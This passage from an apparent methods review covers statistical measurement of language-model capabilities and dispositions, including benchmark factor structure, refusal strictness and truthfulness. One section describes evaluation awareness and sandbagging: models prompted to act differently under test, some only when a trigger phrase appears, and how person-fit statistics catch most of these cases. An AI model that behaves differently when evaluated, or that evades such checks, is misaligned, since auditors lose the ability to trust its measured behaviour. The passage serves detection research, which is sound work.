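| Predictors | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First factor alone | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
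| Three factors, date and scale | 0.438 | 0.800 |

Predicting from three factors instead of the plain mean reduces the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. This result comes from ridge regression, the best-fitting method, which is linear and penalises large weights. With tree-based learners, which split the models into groups by threshold values, the mean predicts better than the three factors.

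The first factor alone predicts poorly, probably because of how Zhu calculates the values. The weights leave out the correlations between factors, which in effect removes from each factor whatever it shares with the others. The first factor therefore keeps little of the general level that makes the mean such a good predictor.

### How both verdicts can hold

The two tests have very different requirements. The eleven eigenvalues after the first add up to only 2.47. To pass parallel analysis, the second eigenvalue would have had to be 1.57, or 64% of that total. It was 37% of the total, and a component of that size can still improve a prediction.

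The tests also differ because the structural test checks for a factor shared by the economic benchmarks in particular, while the predictive test only compares several factors with one index. The three factors improve predictions even more for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra structure extends across the whole battery. Some of it may come from closely related benchmarks, since Terminal-Bench Hard stays among the predictors when Terminal-Bench v2.1 is the target. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test.

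Even a single ability could produce some of the gain. Suppose two tests measure one ability with loadings of 0.9 and 0.5. Their plain average explains 68% of the variance in that ability, but the best weighted sum explains 82%. A regression on three factors can adjust the weights, whereas the mean weights every benchmark equally.

Curved relationships are another possible source. When Zhu used logits, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8%, and with rank correlations it rose to 94.5%. Much of the variance on the other factors may therefore come from curvature, like the false second dimension in the earlier example of easy, medium and hard tests. This would also help to explain the reversal, because a tree-based learner can fit a curve to a single index, so extra factors add less. But these learners had larger errors with either set of predictors, and with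 only about 77 models to learn from, they may instead have overfitted the extra factors. Repeating the prediction test on logits, against an index with fitted weights, would help to separate these explanations.

### Learned encoders against simple baselines

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared twelve ways of filling in hidden scores on the same matrix, including benchmark averages, nearest neighbours, regressions, several low-rank methods and a small neural network. The 15 best configurations on each of two error measures all used either regression or the low-rank method in BenchPress. Many of these configurations were nearly identical, so the two top-15 lists do not show how far behind the other methods were. The regressions also left between 14% and 40% of the hidden scores blank, so their measured errors may leave out the hardest cases.

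Some of the best predictors have no latent variables at all. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict a model's total score on a benchmark from its results on a few questions. Their ridge regression chooses weights w and a constant w₀ to minimise

‖y − (w₀ + Xw)‖² + λ‖w‖²

where X holds known models' results on the chosen questions, y holds their total scores, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. A *kernel* version also uses products of results, so that passing two particular questions together can count for more than the sum of the two. They choose questions that are informative about the total score but overlap little with one another. Except when very few models had taken the benchmark, these methods predicted total scores and rankings better than existing methods, including one based on item response theory.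 An analyst who only wants a total score may therefore not need a latent space.

Helm and colleagues tested the Data Kernel Perspective Space, which places models according to their answers, on up to 95 models. They built an eight-dimensional space from the answers to a few questions and used linear regression to predict the benchmark scores of each held-out model family. The table gives the average error in percentage points for two of their four tasks.

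| Method | LegalBench, 1 question | LegalBench, 64 questions | MATH, 1 question | MATH, 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the known models | 9.3 | 9.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Score on the sampled questions | 46.2 | 4.8 | 35.3 | 3.9 |
| Rasch model | 39.9 | 3.9 | 31.1 | 3.1 |
| Space built from answers | 9.0 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 7.0 |

With one LegalBench question, the space hardly improves on the average of the known models, though it looks far better than the Rasch model. The Rasch model's error is probably so large because the method does not pull its estimate towards that average. With only one pass or fail and no assumption about the population, the best-fitting ability is infinite. Marginal maximum likelihood would avoid this.

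On MATH, a single answer cuts the error by more than a third compared with the average, perhaps because the length and style of a worked solution indicate a model's generation. With 64 questions, however, the space's error is more than twice the Rasch model's. This fits the earlier concern that a text-embedding model may place a right and a wrong answer close together. Combining the methods gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error in most cases.

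All the models in that study had to answer the same questions. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, remove this requirement by comparing answers to similar questions. The affinity between models i and j is

A(i, j) = Σ k(q, r) s(x, y) / Σ k(q, r)

The sums cover all pairs of questions (q, r) where model i answered q and model j answered r. Here k measures how similar the two questions are, and s measures how similar the two answers, x and y, are. The squared distance between models i and j is then A(i, i) + A(j, j) − 2A(i, j). If k is 1 for identical questions and 0 otherwise, only questions both models answered count towards A(i, j), as in the earlier method.

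The study tested this on 18 tasks by hiding half of the scores. With only ten models, predictions that used the text of the answers had an average error of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 13.9 for a low-rank method similar to BenchPress. With all 93 models, the errors were almost equal, at 10.4 and 10.5. The text therefore helps most when few models are available. However, the hidden scores were chosen at random, and the study acknowledges that which scores are missing in practice depends on a model's developer, release date and expected performance.

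None of these studies compares factor analysis, an item response model and a learned encoder on the same hidden results. The work on sparse responses comes closest, but it tests the item response model only on tasks where the new AI model has answered some questions, and the low-rank method only on tasks where it has answered none. Its item response model also performed badly because the AI models shared too few questions to put their abilities on one scale. EmbedLLM compares its learned encoder with nearest neighbours, but not with factor analysis or an item response model.

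### The gain over size, date and family

A dimension that stands for mathematical skill should help to predict results on maths questions that the analyst did not use to build it. If it does not, the analyst has little reason to keep the dimension or its name. A successful prediction is weaker evidence than a failed one, because a representation can predict well by encoding a model's size, release date or developer instead of mathematical skill.

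In the earlier example of eight small and large models, size was the only link between maths and language scores. The maths score still accounts for 89% of the variance in the language score, but size alone accounts for 94%, and adding the maths score to size does not improve the prediction.

The informative figure is therefore the gain over such *covariates*, the known facts about a model other than its results:

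gain = (R² with both − R² with covariates alone) / (1 − R² with covariates alone)

For Zhu's economic benchmarks, the three factors remove (0.800 − 0.459)/(1 − 0.459), or 63%, of the squared error that date and scale leave. This is good evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than a time trend. Most of the gain comes from models' general level, because the plain mean has an R² of 0.771 without any covariates. The baseline's listed covariates do not include developer, and many companies do not publish parameter counts, so the baseline may be too weak.

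Some encoders take covariates as inputs. Song and colleagues calculate each language model's ability vector from a written profile that includes its developer and release date. For a new model with no results, the vector would be a prediction based only on that profile. Such a prediction may be useful for routing questions to models, but it is not a measurement of the new model.

An experimenter can also hold the covariates constant. In their work on classifying models, Helm and colleagues trained 100 variants of one small Qwen model, half of them on data that included politics. The variants shared the same base model, developer and size, so these covariates could not help separate the two groups. Their answers to five questions about politics still separated the groups well.

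A dimension that predicts hidden results only slightly better than model size and date do may still be real, because size may contribute to the skill itself. A large improvement can come from a shared answer format or leaked questions rather than from a real skill, and size and date do not fully capture either one. Hiding every benchmark in one format tests the first explanation, and hiding every model from one developer tests the second.

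## Latent measures of dispositions such as refusal and truthfulness

Dispositions are harder to measure than capabilities. A higher maths score is always better, but a refusal rate can be too high for a model to be useful or too low for it to be safe. Dispositions also change with the prompt. A one-line instruction can make a model much more cautious, but no instruction will make up for algebra it never learned. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it does in ordinary use. It could hide a capability during a test too, but it cannot demonstrate one it lacks.

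### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analyse up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. An answer scores 1 if it is the desired response. This is usually a refusal, but on OR-Bench-Hard, where harmless requests look harmful, it is a helpful answer. The researchers fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark to estimate the abilities used in the factor analysis described earlier, in which three factors explain 77% of the variance and one explains 47%.

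| Benchmark | What it tests | How answers are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
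| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | BLEURT | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String matching | Contextual harm |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |

BLEURT is a trained model that rates how similar an answer is to reference answers, and string matching looks for fixed phrases.

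Ability on HarmBench correlates at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Because of this, scores partly cancel out when the three benchmarks are averaged, and a test of 25 adaptively chosen questions recovers models' ranking on that average with a correlation of only 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard before averaging.

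The reversed average is easier to estimate, but refusing a harmless request raises it, so it measures strictness rather than safety. To measure how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, an evaluator needs something closer to the original average.

The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the first two. As a check, the researchers fitted a multidimensional item response model to the individual questions. One of their criteria favoured two dimensions, and adding a third dimension improved held-out predictions by less than half as much as adding the second. They are confident only that there are at least two factors.

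### Do the factors follow the scoring?

The factors in the table group benchmarks by scoring method. Of the five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests, only the three scored by language models load on the same factor. AdvBench loads on another, with the only other benchmark scored by string matching. Do-Not-Answer loads on a third with TruthfulQA, and both are scored by a smaller trained model instead of a language-model judge.

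A random split of eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would match these scoring groups once in 210 times. That figure exaggerates the coincidence, because it loosely counts a classifier and BLEURT as one method when they work quite differently. The chance that the two string-matched benchmarks would form their own pair is 1 in 14.

Scoring could create a factor if models phrase refusals differently. If a model avoids stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that", string matching would misread its refusals on every benchmark scored that way, while a language-model judge would recognise them. Models' scores on the string-matched benchmarks would then differ partly because of phrasing.

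This explanation is an inference from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' description of the benchmarks, and they do not test it. Their analysis of single questions cannot show whether it is correct, because it uses the same scored answers. They warn that their factor names summarise loadings and do not necessarily refer to validated constructs.

Some results suggest that the factors don't only reflect how the benchmarks are scored. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65, although their benchmarks use different scoring methods. OR-Bench-Hard also loads in the opposite direction from other benchmarks with language-model judges. A judge that mistook ordinary answers for refusals would raise scores on HarmBench and lower them on OR-Bench-Hard, but such errors would have to be very common to produce correlations around −0.7. Refusal strictness is therefore probably a real difference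 between models. The scoring explanation is more plausible for the other two factors, and especially for their separation from refusal strictness.

### Measuring each trait by several methods

Campbell and Fiske's *multitrait-multimethod design*, mentioned earlier for separating subject from answer format, can also separate a disposition from the way it is scored. It measures every trait by every method and has two requirements. *Convergent validity* requires measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate. *Discriminant validity* requires measures of different traits to correlate less strongly than those do, even when they share a method.

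Suppose each score has a loading of 0.8 on its trait and 0.4 on its method, with all traits and methods uncorrelated. Two scores that share only a trait correlate at 0.64, and two that share only a method correlate at 0.16. Swapping the loadings swaps these correlations. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart using a battery that always measures a given trait by the same method, as in the earlier example of maths and history tests.

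Researchers could have one language-model judge rescore the saved answers to all eight safety benchmarks. If differences in scoring produced the factors, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer should move to the refusal strictness factor. If they stay where they are, their content more likely explains their placement. Researchers could also score all the refusal benchmarks by string matching as a second comparison. BLEURT is harder to apply to these benchmarks because it needs reference answers.

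Low correlations between different traits don't show that a method distinguishes them unless measures of the same trait correlate more strongly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares psychological profiles that two automated methods extracted from text. Measures of the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The paper attributes this to differences in the methods' absolute values, but correlations do not depend on absolute values. It also interprets the equally low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method confuses them, but two sets of random numbers would produce the same pattern.

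*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* comes closer to the full design. In it, Contreras measured five traits by having the models rate themselves on a questionnaire and by having 151 people and three language-model judges rate the models' answers to everyday prompts. The table gives the correlations between methods for each trait.

| Trait | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and judges | People and judges |
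|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and judges agree moderately well, but self-ratings hardly agree with people's ratings except on verbosity, and with only 25 models, even that correlation is uncertain. The questionnaire passes the usual internal checks, since its five factors reappear in separate halves of the data and each has a reliability of at least 0.93. Random error in people's ratings is not the main reason for the disagreement, because their ratings of guardedness are reliable enough to allow a correlation of nearly 0.8 with self-ratings, and the actual correlation is −0.14.

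The results for responsiveness suggest that language models may share a bias. Self-ratings agree much better with the language-model judges than with people, and Contreras found that differences in length and formatting do not explain this. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire only against language-model judges would have thought it reasonably valid. But with 25 models, the pattern could still be due to chance.

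Contreras also counted refusal phrases in the answers, but did not use the count because it correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness. Although his phrase list and prompts were different, the result shows that a score based on phrases can be negatively correlated with the trait it is meant to measure.

### Traits with an ideal range

A two-parameter model assumes that more of a trait always makes success more likely. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use a curve that rises and then falls:

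P = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the AI model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question. The first S-shaped curve lowers the chance of success when θ is too low, and the second lowers it when θ is too high. A makes success certain at the middle of the range. The slope a is larger for narrow ranges, which keeps the chance of success near one half at the limits. If u is infinite, the formula becomes the two-parameter model.

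One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest average payoff, $15. A reckless model chooses the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one takes the $10. On their scale of risk aversion, the limits for this question are −3 and 1. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives these chances of choosing correctly.

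| Risk aversion | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 4% | 54% | 100% | 54% | 4% |

If all the questions had this range, a two-parameter model would give the reckless and the overcautious model the same low ability.

PCA can also split a single propensity into two dimensions when questions have different ranges. Suppose three questions have ranges two units wide, centred on −2, 0 and 2, and three models have propensities of −2, 0 and 2. Each model passes the question centred on its propensity and has at most a 7% chance of passing each of the others. The correlations between the questions are then all negative (−0.44, −0.44 and −0.60), and PCA gives two components that explain 53% and 47% of the variance.

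Evaluators can avoid this for refusal by scoring harmful and harmless requests separately. Stricter models then do better on the harmful requests and worse on the harmless ones, a pattern that a negative loading can represent. Averaging the two scores brings the problem back, because a model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing both score 50%.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their method on twelve language models and four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity, they wrote about 250 easy three-option questions and used GPT-4.1 to estimate each question's limits from a rubric. They then gave the models instructions that ranged from strongly discouraging the propensity to strongly encouraging it. In most cases, the instructed level and the estimated propensity correlated at 0.9 or more. But for one model,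 Nemo, the correlation was only 0.12 for introversion.

The curve does not account for guessing. If a question's range is one unit wide, a model one unit outside that range is predicted to succeed about 0.06% of the time, although random guessing would succeed a third of the time. One lucky answer could therefore change the estimate substantially.

The researchers also used ratings of each question's capability and propensity demands to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. On benchmarks left out of training, adding the propensity ratings raised the average AUC by 0.019. As with ADeLe, this result supports the question ratings more than the estimates for the models.

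### How much belongs to the model and how much to the prompt

If instructions can change a propensity this easily, it is unclear how much of it comes from the model itself. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) estimated this for kindness. Language models answer everyday questions, and other models judge which of two answers better fits a written list of values, called a constitution. The judges are not shown which model wrote which answer, and judges that score well themselves get more weight.

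Chang and colleagues combined five language models with five *personas*, which are instructions to behave as, for example, a Taoist or a corporate assistant. One persona was neutral. The persona explained 79% of the variance in kindness scores, and the model explained 21%. They conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. Grouping the 25 scores by model would explain 17% of the variance on average even if the scores were random numbers. The share expected by chance is smaller if personas have consistent effects, so 21% may still be meaningful, but the two published percentages are not enough to tell.

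The 79% includes all variation within each model, not only consistent effects of personas. Suppose model A scores 60 with one persona and 40 with another, while model B scores 40 and 60. Both personas average 50, but the calculation would attribute all the variance to the persona. The variance actually comes from an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the persona depends on the model.

A large persona effect does not rule out a stable trait. If an empathetic persona raised every model's kindness score by the same amount, the models' ranking would stay the same. Interactions between model and persona are a bigger problem because they can change the ranking. Correlating the models' scores under one persona with their scores under another would test this directly.

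Changing the questions also affects the ranking. Grok 4 ranked fourth of five models for kindness on questions from Reddit, but second on questions from volunteers who were testing chatbots. Three of the ten pairs of models changed order between the two sets of questions. An evaluator should therefore report a disposition for a particular model, set of instructions and type of question, and call it a trait of the model only if the ranking holds across several combinations of instructions and question type.

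### Self-ratings that collapse to one factor

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to give seven ratings of themselves, each from 1 to 10, after each task. Four ratings concerned competence (effort, understanding, ability and confidence), and three concerned feelings or goals (pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance). The researchers treat the ratings only as possible predictors of failure and do not claim that the models have feelings.

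They ran a separate factor analysis for each model, with one row per completed task. The ratings formed two factors in most of the larger models, roughly competence and feelings, but only one in the smaller models. Size doesn't fully explain this difference, because GPT-OSS-20B and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B also had one factor, while the non-reasoning version of the same Qwen model had two.

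In the smallest models, effort ratings rose and fell with the other ratings, although a model that finds a task easy should report high ability and low effort. The simplest explanation is that these models tend to rate everything high on some tasks and everything low on others. Their "confidence" ratings would then reflect this tendency as much as any judgement about the answer.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked whether the ratings stay the same when a model gives only one at a time, and found high agreement. But the four models they tested included none of the smallest, which are the most likely to give similar numbers out of habit.

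These factors describe how one model's ratings vary from task to task, so they don't establish a stable trait, which would have to distinguish one model from another. A model could have two clear factors even if its average confidence rating changed every week. The results give a reason not to compare self-ratings across models, because a rating that belongs to a separate competence factor in one model and a general factor in another violates measurement invariance.

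The ratings can still help predict performance on a task, even if they don't measure a lasting disposition. In many of the models, effort ratings predicted failure better than confidence ratings did.

### Models that behave differently under test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose model A refuses 60% of harmful requests in ordinary use but 90% when it recognises a test, while model B refuses 80% in both cases. The test ranks A above B, although B is stricter in ordinary use. If recognising a test changed every model's behaviour by the same amount, the ranking would not change. When models differ in how often they recognise tests or in how much their behaviour changes as a result, a dimension named "refusal" partly measures those differences.

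*Person-fit statistics* measure how unusual a model's pattern of answers is for its estimated ability, so they can reveal some of these changes. Suppose two models take a four-question test whose questions all have the same discrimination.

| Question | Expected chance of a safe answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | safe | unsafe |
| 2 | 70% | safe | unsafe |
| 3 | 30% | unsafe | safe |
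| 4 | 10% | unsafe | safe |

Both models give two safe answers and have the same estimated ability. The log-probability of A's answers is −0.9, and that of B's is −7.0. Models at this ability average −1.9, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The person-fit statistic l_z is the distance from that average in standard deviations, which is 0.9 for A and −4.8 for B. An auditor would want to know why B fails where safe answers are common and succeeds where they are rare.

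Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this statistic on models they had instructed to be more cautious during an evaluation. They call this *sandbagging*, which usually means deliberate underperformance, although here the added caution raised the models' safety scores. It applied to every question, to one category of harm, or only to questions containing a trigger phrase. The auditors set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

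At that threshold, person-fit detected between 80% and 100% of selective changes, depending on the wording of the instruction and the type of change, though each of these rates comes from only 10 or 11 runs. It detected only 35% of the changes that applied to every question.

Uniform changes are hard to detect for the same reason as an advantage that covers a whole battery. The item response model gives the AI system a higher level, and the pattern of answers looks normal, so the auditor needs earlier results for comparison. Comparing the system's level on a 40-question test with its earlier level detected 84% of uniform changes, and the two methods together detected between 94% and 97% of each type of change.

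A 10% rate of false alarms is a serious limitation when sandbagging is rare. If 5 of 100 models sandbag and the auditor catches nearly all of them, the auditor will also flag about nine or ten ordinary models, so only about a third of the flags will be correct. The threshold is also reliable only if the models used to set it were not behaving differently under test.

Earlier results help only if they come from before the change. If a model has always been more cautious in tests, it will show the same level of caution each time, so comparing tests will not reveal that it behaves differently in ordinary use. The auditor would have to compare its test answers with its answers to similar requests in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that they studied prompted models, and that a model trained to evade these checks might succeed.

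### Changing one disposition at a time

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the realist definition of validity to language models. Under this definition, a measure is valid only if the disposition causes the score, which correlations cannot show. An experiment can test this by changing one disposition and checking whether its measure changes while the measures of other dispositions do not.

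Researchers have done the first half of this test in several ways. *MindShift* (2025) gave language models prompts that described a psychological bias, then had the models complete the MMPI, a clinical personality questionnaire. In large models, scores moved in the expected direction 95% to 100% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that the questionnaire is valid for language models. But a model told it has a trait can answer the matching questions accordingly, so the result may show only that the model follows instructions.

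*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) strengthened or weakened a model's internal features and checked whether the model's answers moved along a named personality trait. A language-model judge accepted 286 of 723 candidate features, a panel of three psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103. The paper emphasises that the judge found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of those the judge accepted. An automated check of this kind would make many of the named traits look better supported than they are.

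Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a constitution about being loving, on which it had scored 1426, the lowest of six models. The fine-tuned model scored 1573, and the original model scored 1579 when given the constitution as a prompt, without fine-tuning. The judges used the same constitution, so the fine-tuned model may have gained partly by echoing its wording. Chang and colleagues did not report the fine-tuned model's scores on their other constitutions, such as conservatism, which would have shown whether the training affected only the intended trait.

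All these results concern the trait that the researchers meant to change, so a measure of general agreeableness labelled "loving" could have produced them too. To test the safety factors more fully, a developer could train separate copies of one model and measure each copy in several ways. If the measures are valid, the results should look like this.

| Training | Harmful requests refused, as rated by people | String-matching score | Truthfulness score |
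|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse more harmful requests | Rises | Rises | Same |
| Answer more truthfully | Same | Same | Rises |
| Refuse the same requests, but in stock phrases | Same | Same | Same |

The third copy tests the scoring explanation. If its string-matching score rises but people see no change in what it refuses, the score depends on wording. The developer would also need a copy trained on unrelated text, because any further training might shift refusals. All the copies should be tested on kinds of request that did not appear in the training.

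An unexpected change in another measure does not necessarily mean that the measure is faulty. If training a model to refuse more also raises its truthfulness score, the two dispositions may be linked, or the scoring rule may count evasive answers as truthful. Comparing truthfulness scores from before and after training, using only questions on which the model commits to an answer, would help separate these explanations.
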